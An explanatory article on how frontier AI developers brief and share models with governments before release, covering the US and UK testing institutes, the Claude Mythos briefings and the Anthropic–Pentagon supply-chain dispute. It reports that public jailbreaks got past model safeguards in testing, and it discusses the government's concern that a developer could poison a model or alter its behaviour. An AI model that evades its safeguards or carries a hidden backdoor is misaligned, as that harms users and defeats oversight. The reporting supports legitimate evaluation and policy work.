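# Government briefings on frontier AI models before release, and how states and companies assess the security risks together

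## What is a pre-release briefing, and how did the practice begin?

In a pre-release briefing, an AI developer tells government officials what a model can do, what risks it poses and how the company plans to release it, before the public can use it. These briefings cover frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models among the most capable of their time. Officials mostly want to know whether such a model could help someone break into computer systems or make a biological or chemical weapon. Some developers also let government testers use the model. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI have signed agreements with the US government that allow this.

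Nearly all pre-release briefings are voluntary. No federal statute in the United States requires a company to show the government a model before selling it, and EO 14409, the executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, called only for a voluntary early-access framework. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, objected that the order lays the groundwork for a workable system but leaves companies free to ignore it.

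### Five steps, from notice to prohibition

A government can involve itself in a release a little or a lot. The possibilities form a rough ladder.

1. The developer gives notice that a model is coming. From early 2024 until January 2025 US companies had a legal duty close to this one: they had to tell the Commerce Department when they were training, or planned to train, a very large model.
2. The developer briefs officials on the model's abilities and its own plans. Anthropic did so over Claude Mythos Preview, which it announced on 7 April 2026 and withheld from general release because of its hacking ability.
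3. Government testers get access to the model. In October 2024 American and British testers had Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet for a limited period before customers did.
4. Officials ask the developer to delay or limit the release. Suppose testers find that a model can break into software that most hospitals use. Officials might ask the company to wait a month while the software's maker repairs it, or to serve only vetted customers until then. The company may refuse.
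5. The government forbids the release, or makes it conditional on a licence. In June 2026 the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter, a notice telling one company that a named item needs an export licence. According to Mills (2026), in *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026*, the letter covered the company's Mythos and Fable models and came after researchers had found ways past their safety guardrails.

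Officials who are briefed on a model learn the results of the tests the company chose to run, while officials with access to the model can also run their own, including tests the company never thought of. Even a polite request from a government with export-control powers is closer to a prohibition than it looks, because the company knows the government could use those powers.

### Why each side needs the other

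A trained model consists of billions of numbers, called weights, stored on the developer's computers. Nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do from the size of its training run, so developers find out by testing it. Before release, only the developer can run these tests, unless it gives someone else access. A government without access has to wait and test the model after release. AISI, the British government's AI testing institute, did this in April 2024, when it tested publicly available language models on hacking, chemistry and biology, safeguards and autonomy. Those tests were useful, but criminals could already use the same models.

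Developers also need expertise that governments have. A company can easily test its model on hacking puzzles from a student competition, but judging whether the model would really help a hostile intelligence service, or someone building a weapon, takes people who know how such things work, and much of what they know is classified. The US government employs those people. When its AI Safety Institute tested OpenAI's o1 in late 2024, specialists from two security agencies helped with the hacking tests, and specialists from the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security helped with the biology tests, according to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark cited the institute's "wide expertise" as the company's reason for signing an agreement with it, in a statement quoted in FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements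 with US AI Safety Institute*. Companies may also prefer a voluntary arrangement to a statute, though that motive is harder to document.

Much of the testing concerns security flaws. A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker can use, and an exploit is the code or method that uses it. A zero-day is a flaw the software's maker doesn't know about and has therefore had zero days to fix. A model that is good at finding zero-days helps whoever gets it first. If the software's maker gets the model a few weeks before the public does, it can fix flaws that it would otherwise be racing attackers to find.

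A safeguard is anything a developer adds to stop a model from helping with harmful requests, such as refusal training or a filter that blocks dangerous answers. A jailbreak is a way around those safeguards, often a cleverly worded prompt. Testers care about the model both with and without its safeguards, because a model that refuses to write an exploit may still be able to write one, and someone could use that ability by jailbreaking the model or stealing its weights. Developers therefore often give the US government's testers versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

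### The agencies and what they can require

The main US testing body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which was called the US AI Safety Institute until 2025. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. CAISI cannot require developers to do anything and works through voluntary agreements with them. In June 2026 it still had no basis in statute, though a House committee advanced a bill that month to give it one, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

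CAISI is also small, and in late 2026 its position is shaky. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story, puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets. It has no permanent head and has stopped publishing its research. Its staff report informally to a White House office. Critics worry that officials might soften findings to please the industry, while others hope that being closer to the president will bring the centre more money. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) reports that the Trump administration adopted "Super Intelligence" as its term for AI in September 2026. By October CAISI had taken its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

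The Commerce Department itself administers export controls, which are legally binding. It can require a company to get a licence before sending a named technology abroad. The same rules cover a "deemed export", the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States. Breaking the rules carries penalties, although Congress did not write the underlying powers with chatbots in mind.

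Three more US bodies take part, none with a general power to make a developer hand over an unreleased model. The National Security Agency (NSA) collects foreign signals intelligence and protects the government's most sensitive networks, and its security rules bind the operators of those networks. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) can order civilian federal agencies to fix their systems, but its orders do not reach private AI companies. The Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD), in the White House, advises the president and coordinates policy. ONCD has the least formal power of the three, but its director, Sean Cairncross, may have more say than the law suggests. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a report that the commerce secretary had invited Cairncross and the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, to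 manage CAISI jointly, and that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House and report to them.

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until 2025, does this job in Britain. The government gave it no statutory power to demand a model, so it too gets access by agreement.

### From a promise to a duty, 2023

The practice began with pledges that seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) announced at the White House on 21 July 2023. In the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), the companies agreed to have their systems tested before release, partly by independent experts, and to share information about risks with governments.

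The full text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), is more cautiously worded. The companies undertook to "work toward" sharing information on dangerous capabilities and on attempts to get round safeguards, but they did not promise to show officials a model before its release. The pledges on particular models applied only to models more powerful overall than any then on the market, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. The companies intended all the pledges to lapse once regulation covered the same issues.

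Three months later President Biden turned part of this into an obligation. EO 14110, the White House's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023), dated 30 October, relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct industry for national defence. It told the Commerce Department to collect three kinds of information from developers of "dual-use foundation models", roughly, large general models that could seriously threaten security:

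- what training they were doing or planning, and how they protected it from attack;
- who owned and held the weights, and how they guarded them;
- how the models did in red-team tests, in which testers play the attacker to find flaws.

Until officials worked out something better, computing power decided which models counted. A developer had to report any model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations, or more than 10<sup>23</sup> if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Owners of very large computing clusters, those with a theoretical peak of 10<sup>20</sup> operations a second, had to report them too. A cluster of exactly that size, running flat out, would reach the 10<sup>26</sup> mark in a million seconds, a little under twelve days. Computing power is a crude stand-in for danger, but a company can estimate it before training starts, when there are no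 abilities to measure. (EO 14409 instead uses a classified test of a model's hacking skill.)

The duty was in force by the end of January 2024, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order* (2024). Companies had to hand over the results of their red-team tests, but the reporting section gave the government no right to use a model itself. Until NIST had written its testing guidance, a company had to report only the results of whatever tests it had run. Of the steps on the ladder, the law covered only notice and a kind of written briefing.

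### Bletchley and the first government tests

On 1 and 2 November 2023 the British government held an AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. On the second day ten governments, the European Union and ten companies put their names to a statement on testing, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023). China attended the summit but is not listed on the statement. In its summary as chair, the UK government described an agreement to "state-led testing" of the next generation of models before release, but the statement was weaker. In it, governments only recognised "their increasing role" in seeing that outside evaluations happen, subject to local law. A UK government press release probably describes the outcome most fairly, as a move away from relying solely on companies to judge safety.

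Britain launched its AI Safety Institute at the summit, and by spring 2024 the institute had tested one frontier model before deployment. The United States set up its own institute after Biden's order, and on 29 August 2024 that institute announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* says that each company signed a memorandum giving the U.S. institute access to its major new models before and after release. The memoranda are not legally binding, according to Jackson's *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (2024).

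The upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the first model to be tested by both the US and UK AI Safety Institutes with published results. The two teams ran separate tests side by side, so the word "joint" applies only loosely, and MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024) puts it in quotation marks for that reason. The teams tested biology, hacking, software development and safeguards, compared the model with three others, and gave Anthropic their findings before the release on 22 October. NIST published a summary four weeks later, in *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*.

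The model showed little unusual hacking ability. It solved 13 of the US team's 40 public challenges (32.5%), while the best comparison model solved 14 (35%). The British team, using a partly private set, found it somewhat better than its rivals on "apprentice"-level tasks, at 36% against 29%. Publicly available jailbreaks got past the model's safeguards in most of the American tests, and the British testers also got round them routinely. Both institutes noted that other companies' models had the same weakness and that a developer may have further defences. Anthropic released the model despite these results, which it was free to do.

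OpenAI's o1 followed in December 2024. It solved 45% of the same 40 challenges, including three in cryptography that none of the comparison models had solved. On the British set, it scored 36%, while the best comparison model scored 46%. The test also showed that testers with early access may underrate a model because they receive an unfinished version. The version of o1 that the institutes received had trouble using software tools and formatting its answers, so the testers had to build workarounds. NIST warned that a better-tuned version might score higher on many of the tests.

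### Revocation and new names, 2025

Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, the first day of his new term, in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). The duty to submit safety test results ended that day, according to IAPP's *Trump rescinds Biden's AI safety executive order*. This compulsory part of the American system had lasted about a year. The voluntary memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI had never depended on that duty, and they remain in place.

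Both institutes then dropped the word "safety". The British one became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The American one became CAISI in June, with a sharper change of tone. In the Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". The work itself changed less. CAISI would still make voluntary agreements with developers and test their models, now with a focus on "demonstrable risks" such as hacking, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It also gained the task of assessing foreign AI systems for back doors and other hidden dangers.

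The Department of Commerce had put CAISI in charge of unclassified evaluations. Within a year, on 5 May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that also allow testing in classified settings. By then it had renegotiated its older agreements to fit the new administration's priorities. NIST said CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models that were still unreleased.

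## What was the US government told about Claude Mythos?

Before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, it told senior US officials what the model could do for attackers and defenders. This briefing made pre-release government briefings widely known, partly because Anthropic considered the model too dangerous to release openly, and partly because Anthropic was suing the government over a Pentagon decision to label the company a security risk. Almost everything known about the briefing comes from Anthropic or anonymous sources.

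| Date (2026) | Event | Who the information comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 26 March | A leaked draft reveals the model | The draft, and an Anthropic spokesperson |
| By 29 March | Anthropic warns top officials privately | Unnamed people |
| Before 7 April | Anthropic briefs CISA, CAISI and others | Anthropic, mostly through an unnamed company official |
| 7 April | Anthropic announces the model and withholds it from general release | Anthropic |
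| 13 April | Jack Clark confirms the talks with the government | Clark, on the record |
| 14 April | The federal chief information officer writes to departments about access | His email, which Bloomberg saw |
| 17 April | Dario Amodei meets Susie Wiles and Scott Bessent | White House and Anthropic statements; unnamed people for Bessent's part |
| By 21 April | The NSA is using the model | Two unnamed people |

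### The leak and the private warnings

Anthropic's staff had been using an early version of Mythos since 24 February, according to the system card, the technical report Anthropic published with the model. The public found out a month later by accident. *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic had left a draft blog post and close to 3,000 other unpublished files in a data store that anyone could search. In the draft, Anthropic called the model "currently far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities" and said it planned to give it first to organisations that could use it to strengthen their own code. A spokesperson blamed "human error" for the leak and confirmed that a few early customers were testing the model.

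Three days later, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Anthropic was privately warning top government officials that Mythos made large-scale cyberattacks much more likely in 2026. This is the most specific public account of what officials heard, but it is a reporter's paraphrase. It does not give a date for the first warning, so Anthropic may have warned officials sooner because of the leak.

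The warnings may have reached Vice President JD Vance before the launch. Reuters' *Vance, Bessent questioned tech giants on AI security before Anthropic's Mythos release* (2026) relays a CNBC report that Vance and Treasury Secretary Bessent held a call with Anthropic chief executive Amodei and other technology bosses a week before the release. TheWrap's *JD Vance Holds AI Wake-Up Call With Tech CEOs* traces Vance's concern to a White House briefing on Mythos, but places his call in the same week as a report that outsiders had gained access to the model, which suggests the call came after the launch. The lists of participants also differ, so these may have been two calls.

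Anthropic told Platformer, for *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*, that before the launch it had described the model's offensive and defensive abilities to senior officials, including staff at CISA and CAISI. An unnamed company official told Bloomberg much the same, in a story the Miami Herald ran as *White House works to give U.S. agencies Anthropic Mythos AI*. Defense One's *Spy agencies eye new Anthropic AI model that spots cyber flaws* (2026) quotes a company official as saying that bringing the government in early "was a priority from the start". The reports agree, but the same person may have spoken to all three outlets, so they don't confirm one another.

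Being briefed on Mythos did not guarantee access to it. Two weeks after the launch, CISA still could not use the model, according to two unnamed people in Axios' *Scoop: CISA lacks access to Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), although CAISI was reportedly testing it. By July, CISA had access and was using Mythos to check government code, according to three unnamed people in Insurance Journal's *US Cyber Agency Is Using Anthropic’s Mythos to Audit Government Code* (2026).

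Anthropic says in the system card that "government organizations" tested the model before the announcement for risks including hacking, weapons of mass destruction and loss of human control, but it doesn't name them or their countries. Britain's AI Security Institute published its own evaluation and may well have been one of them. It is less clear whether any American agency had hands-on access before 7 April. Anthropic told Platformer that it had offered to help the US government evaluate Mythos, but Platformer could not find out whether officials had accepted.

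Many officials were told nothing about Claude Mythos. Defense One's *Feds want Mythos—and clear usage guidance from the White House* (2026) described frustration among the people who run federal agencies' computer systems, who mainly blamed ONCD, the White House cyber office. "Nobody briefed us," one unnamed person complained. Anthropic itself had by then briefed agencies' chief information officers on 7 and 8 May, and members of the House Homeland Security Committee in mid-May, according to Washington Technology's *Anthropic held cyberthreat briefings with agency CIOs last month* (2026).

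### What Anthropic said the model could do

The public announcement, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), is probably the best guide to what the company told officials in private. Anthropic wrote that AI models could now beat all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. In a few weeks, it said, Mythos had found thousands of zero-days, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and had found nearly all of them without human guidance. It gave three examples:

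- a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it;
- a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem;
- several flaws in the core of Linux, the system that runs most of the world's servers, which Mythos combined to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of the machine.

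The maintainers of all three programs had fixed these flaws by the day of the announcement. Most of the other flaws had not yet been fixed, so for many of them Anthropic published only a cryptographic hash of the details. A hash is a short code computed from a text. It doesn't reveal the text, but it lets the company prove later that it had the details when it published the hash.

Anthropic withheld Mythos to keep these skills from attackers, and gave selected companies and maintainers of important software a head start on fixing flaws. The company hopes to offer equally capable models to everyone once it has safeguards that reliably block their most dangerous outputs. It planned to try those safeguards first on a weaker model.

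Anthropic states in the system card that its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary policy on catastrophic risks, did not require it to hold Mythos back. It concluded overall that catastrophic risks "remain low". Anthropic was therefore telling the public that the model could severely damage the world's software, and also that it fell short of the kind of danger the policy was written to prevent. The two statements are compatible, but the second got much less attention.

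### "The government has to know about this stuff"

Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder who heads its policy work, confirmed the talks at a conference on 13 April. "Our position is the government has to know about this stuff," he said, according to Semafor's *Anthropic co-founder* (2026). He promised that Anthropic would also talk to officials about its next models. It is unclear from his remarks when the briefings took place. Semafor quotes him as saying "we talk to them about Mythos", while Cyber Daily's *Anthropic co-founder confirms Trump admin was informed about Mythos AI model* (2026) gives the verb as "talked".

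Clark argued that private companies are building technology that will transform the economy and affects national security, so the state needs new ways of working with them. He called the Pentagon quarrel "a narrow contracting dispute" that shouldn't get in the way. He also said Mythos was not "a special model". He predicted that other companies would have similar systems within months, and that Chinese developers would release comparable models for anyone to download within 12 to 18 months. If he was right, officials were getting early notice of what many models would soon be able to do, and keeping one model off the market could only delay the spread of those abilities.

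Clark asked only that the government know about the model, not that it have a say over it. The journalist Derek Thompson had pressed him on this in a March interview. Thompson pointed out that AI companies compare their technology to nuclear weapons, yet the obvious lesson is that private firms should not control it. Clark replied that Anthropic had worked for years with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency responsible for the US nuclear stockpile, to test what its models knew about nuclear technology. That work shows that a company and an agency can test a model together, but it doesn't answer Thompson's question about who should control the technology.

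### The White House meeting and the talks on federal use

By mid-April, officials wanted to use Mythos themselves. Gregory Barbaccia, the federal chief information officer, wrote to Cabinet departments on 14 April that his office was setting up protections so the departments could begin using it. He mentioned "potentially releasing a modified version of the model to agencies", but gave no date and made no firm promise.

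Three days later Amodei went to the White House to meet Wiles, the president's chief of staff. Bessent joined them, according to people briefed on the meeting who are cited in Axios's *Scoop: Bessent and Wiles met Anthropic's Amodei in sign of thaw* (2026). The White House called the "introductory meeting" productive and constructive, and said it had covered ways to collaborate and the balance between innovation and safety. Anthropic's statement was similarly positive and mentioned cybersecurity, America's lead in AI and AI safety. Neither side announced a decision. When reporters asked President Trump about the meeting, he replied "I have no idea", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Meeting Was Productive, White House Says* (2026).

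Unnamed sources gave more detail. A Trump adviser told Axios that the matter had gone up to Wiles because everyone was complaining, and that her job was to listen to Amodei and decide how much of what he said to believe. Another person said that both sides wanted to keep the Pentagon dispute separate from the rest of the government's dealings with the company.

Axios' *Scoop: NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* cites two unnamed people who said the NSA already had the model. One of them said that others in the Defense Department, which oversees the NSA, were also using it, even though the department was trying to cut Anthropic off. Axios could not say what the NSA was doing with the model, and the agency did not respond. In June, Senator Mark Warner told a hearing what the NSA's chief, Joshua Rudd, had told him about Mythos and classified systems, according to TechRadar's *Vulnerabilities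 uncovered in secret US government systems and software*. Warner's account is second-hand, but it is better evidence because he and Rudd are both named.

### Were the warnings publicity?

Some people in the government thought Anthropic was frightening officials to win them over. "They're using this Mythos cyber weapon to find friendly ears in the government," an unnamed official said in Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist*, adding that it was working. The timing fits that view, since Anthropic had lost the Pentagon as a customer and faced a government-wide ban, and its chief executive was in the White House ten days after the launch. But the same official said the government had a responsibility to evaluate every model, which is hard if companies keep quiet about them.

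Outside critics focused more on the public launch. The security expert Bruce Schneier called it "very much a PR play", though he also thought people were right to worry, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's Mythos is moving between governments faster than regulators can agree*. The same article reports that Stanislav Fort, who founded the security company AISLE, had shown that eight much smaller models could detect one of the flaws whose discovery Anthropic had presented as a feat. In a harsher interview with The Tech Report, *Claude Mythos Is Mostly "Marketing Hype"*, Schneier said that many smaller models were just as capable. The AI critic Gary Marcus wrote in *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown* that "we were played" to a degree. He acknowledged that the smaller models had worked on a simplified version of the task and that Mythos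 was more sophisticated.

David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser and a regular critic of Anthropic, said that you have to ask whether any warning from the company is a tactic, but that its warning about Mythos was "more on the real side". He reasoned that as a model gets better at writing code, it also gets better at finding bugs and combining them into an attack. *White House chief of staff to meet with Anthropic CEO* (Boak and O'Brien, 2026) quotes both Sacks and UK AISI, which found Mythos a "step up" over earlier models.

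The danger looks real, and the critics' stronger argument concerns how far ahead of other models Mythos was. Anthropic gained from the attention, and it could have briefed officials and given software makers the model without a large public launch. But the model's existence had already leaked, and a private programme with dozens of companies would have been hard to keep secret.

### What is still unknown

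Nobody has published what Anthropic showed the officials. The company official who spoke to Bloomberg said the briefings covered Mythos' "full capabilities", which could mean anything from a slide presentation to a live hacking demonstration. It matters whether officials saw details of the unrepaired flaws, because CISA would want those details so it could protect networks, but an intelligence agency could also use them to break into other countries' systems.

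It is also unclear whether officials could have objected to the release plan, or whether any did. Anthropic presents the decision as its own. Later, in late April, an unnamed official told the Wall Street Journal that the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to widen access from about 50 organisations to 120, according to The Next Web. The official cited the risk of misuse and a fear that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve more users without slowing the government's service. Anthropic replied on the record that "compute is not a constraint" and that it was discussing additional users with the government, according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026). On 2 June the company added about 150 organisations, after what its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) describes as several weeks of close collaboration with its partners, the government and others. Officials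 had evidently gained some influence over who got the model, though Anthropic doesn't say whether they had to approve the list.

Neither Anthropic's documents nor the press accounts mention minutes, slides or an attendance list from the Mythos briefings, though agencies may well have kept notes. In August the watchdog group Protect Democracy Project asked the Commerce Department and the White House science office for records about the government's later review framework, including its text, the companies taking part and its legal basis. The group's *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026) does not cover records of the Mythos briefings.

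## Why were Anthropic and the Pentagon in court?

Anthropic had been suing the government for a month when it announced Mythos in April 2026. The dispute began over a contract. The Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for anything the law allows. Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack people without a human making the decision. The department responded by designating Anthropic a supply chain risk, which means it found that the company endangers national security systems. Anthropic challenged the designation in two federal courts, winning most of its case in San Francisco in August and losing in Washington in September. For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems.

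### How a usage policy became a contract term

The fullest account of the negotiations is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin drew on both sides' emails and sworn statements. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon got Claude Gov, the version for national security customers, through other companies' platforms. Those companies had to accept Anthropic's usage policy, a list of things customers agree not to do with the model, so the policy also limited what the military could do. The policy for defence work was looser than the public one. It allowed uses such as offensive hacking and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but it always prohibited the two uses in dispute.

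Anthropic had no technical way to enforce those limits. It couldn't see what the department asked Claude to do, so it probably wouldn't have known about a breach unless somebody told it.

At first the department did not object to the limits. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The dispute began that autumn, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's own AI platform. Officials told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses", which the press often reports as "all lawful purposes". On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to include a clause of this kind in every contract for AI services.

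Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on weapons and surveillance. Chief executive Dario Amodei told Emil Michael, the under secretary negotiating for the department, that Claude was not yet reliable enough for the weapons work, given the harm a mistake might cause. He also argued that the law on surveillance was out of date. If an agency lawfully bought millions of location records from a data broker, a few analysts could do little with them, but a model could assemble them into a record of where everyone goes. Because the purchase would be legal, a promise to obey the law would not prevent this.

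The department wanted control. Hegseth met Anthropic's representatives on 24 February and called their concerns "understandable", but he said other vendors had never raised them and none would hold "any veto power" over the department. Michael complained more specifically that Anthropic had told officials at a December meeting that they would have to call the company in real time if they wanted an exception to one of its limits. Lin read this as an offer of flexibility, while Michael described it as a demand for an "approval role" in military operations.

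The Pentagon also said it did not intend to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. If so, the two sides were disputing who decides how Claude may be used, rather than any particular surveillance programme or weapon.

### The ultimatum

Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February. If the company refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act, the 1950 law behind Biden's reporting duty, to make it supply Claude without restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Anthropic is a danger to national security and the second implies that it is essential.

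Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February. The next afternoon, in a post on Truth Social, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation on X and added that no company doing business with the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Read literally, this would have stopped a company that sells boots to the army from using Claude for any purpose, including answering customers' emails.

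Michael signed a four-page risk memo on 2 March, Hegseth made his determination on 3 March, and Anthropic received notice on 4 March. That morning, Michael was still emailing Amodei about contract language, and wrote, "I think we are very close here." The department's chief information officer then ordered staff to remove the company's products within 180 days.

### What the two statutes require

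Hegseth used two laws. The older is section 3252 of Title 10 of the US Code, which Congress passed because it feared that foreign suppliers could plant flaws in military computer systems. It defines a supply chain risk as the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a national security system in order to spy on it or degrade it. Before excluding a supplier, the secretary must:

- consult procurement officials, and under the department's own rules get a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence;
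- find in writing that the exclusion is necessary and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available;
- tell congressional committees what less intrusive measures the department considered, and why they would not do.

The second law is section 4713 of Title 41, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Its definition is wider because it covers the risk that "any person" might sabotage a product or manipulate its design, so the government does not have to show that the supplier is an adversary. An agency normally has to warn the supplier and let it respond, but in urgent cases the agency can act first and hear from the supplier afterwards.

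Challenges under the two laws go to different courts. A supplier excluded under the 2018 act has 60 days to petition the Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit, as Hickey (2026) explains in *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination*. Challenges under section 3252 go to an ordinary district court. Anthropic therefore filed in both courts on 9 March. Neither law is related to the export controls that the Commerce Department used against the company in June.

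| | San Francisco | Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court, Judge Lin | D.C. Circuit, three judges |
| Actions challenged | Section 3252 designation, Trump's order, Hegseth's post | Section 4713 designation |
| Early ruling | 26 March: Lin suspends all three | 8 April: the judges refuse to suspend it |
| Main ruling | 27 August: Anthropic wins most claims | 25 September: the Pentagon wins 2–1 |
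| Next step | Lin orders a permanent injunction | 13 October: Anthropic asks the full court to rehear the case |

The designation was much narrower for contractors than Hegseth's post. Justice Department lawyers told Lin's court that the section 3252 designation applied only where Anthropic was a formal subcontractor on a Pentagon project. They said contractors could keep using Claude for other work, and could use it under a general licence to write software for a national security system unless the Pentagon separately told them not to. A law firm's summary, *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, lists these assurances.

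But contractors did not have them in early March. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) warned contractors that they might receive instructions not to use Anthropic's products, and advised them to check their contracts. More than a hundred business customers told Anthropic they were worried about the government's actions, and one partner switched to a rival model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.

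### San Francisco: retaliation for speech

Lin issued a preliminary injunction on 26 March, pausing the ban until she could decide the case. The government had argued that the posts by Trump and Hegseth had no legal force and so could do no irreparable harm, according to Axios' *Judge temporarily blocks Pentagon's ban on Anthropic* (2026). Lin disagreed, and found that Anthropic would probably prove the measures unlawful. She rejected as "Orwellian" the idea that the government could brand an American company a potential saboteur for disagreeing with it. She wrote that the department "could just stop using Claude" if officials were worried about the chain of command, according to Michigan Public's *Judge temporarily blocks Trump administration's Anthropic ban* (2026).

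The injunction left the department free to switch from Claude to other suppliers by lawful means (Lin, 2026). The department's technology chief said the ban still stood (Breaking Defense, 2026), and his claim had some basis because the section 4713 designation was not before Lin.

In August Lin gave final judgment without a trial, since the main facts were not in dispute. By then Anthropic had rebutted the government's original account of the danger. Michael had warned in a memo that Anthropic might switch Claude off or change its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic's staff testified that they could do neither. A model installed on the Pentagon's systems does not change. To alter its behaviour, Anthropic would have to train a new model, which the department and its contractors would test before anyone used it. The government offered no evidence against this.

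The government argued that Anthropic might "poison" a future model before delivering it. Lin's August order answers that the department tests each model and chooses when to install it, and that any other AI supplier could also poison a model. The second answer is stronger, because testers can miss a behaviour that a developer has deliberately hidden. It means the government needs a reason to distrust Anthropic in particular.

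The government's stated reasons made free speech an issue in the case. To win a retaliation claim under the First Amendment, a company must show that the Constitution protects what it said, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government can still win if it proves that it would have done the same anyway. Its lawyers argued that it would have, because Anthropic had refused an essential contract term and the department would have seen the same risk even if Amodei had never spoken publicly.

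The timing doesn't show whether the government was reacting to Anthropic's refusal or to its public statement, because the statement on 26 February was also the refusal. The documents are more informative. Michael's memo lists Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the things that raised its risk level. It also lists the contract terms, but the department had accepted the same two restrictions for two years while clearing the company for secret work. Lin found no mention of a supply chain risk in the government's records from before the argument became public. The "very close" email also didn't fit with a fear of sabotage. At the hearing, she asked the government's lawyer whether ending a contract solely to stop criticism of the president would violate the First Amendment, and the lawyer would not give a yes or no answer.

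Lin also ruled for Anthropic on several other grounds:

- **Due process.** The government damaged the company's reputation and took away its right to compete for federal work without first letting it respond. Anthropic could easily have corrected the mistake about switching Claude off.
- **The definition.** Section 3252 is aimed at hidden sabotage, and a company that openly insists on a contract term is doing nothing hidden.
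- **The procedure.** Hegseth told Congress that no milder measure would work but did not discuss any. The risk assessment came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract, and not from the under secretary for intelligence.
- **The ban on contractors.** The government conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth to forbid them all from dealing with Anthropic.

She rejected Anthropic's separate claim that Trump had exceeded the president's constitutional powers.

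### Washington: deference in wartime

On 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the section 4713 designation, although it accepted that Anthropic would probably "suffer some irreparable harm", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026). The United States had gone to war with Iran at the end of February. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having a court manage the military's AI purchases during a conflict, according to the case record in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. They agreed to hear the case quickly. In June the Pentagon reconsidered the designation and kept it, as MLex reported in *US DoD reaffirmed Anthropic's supply chain risk designation, appeals court told*.

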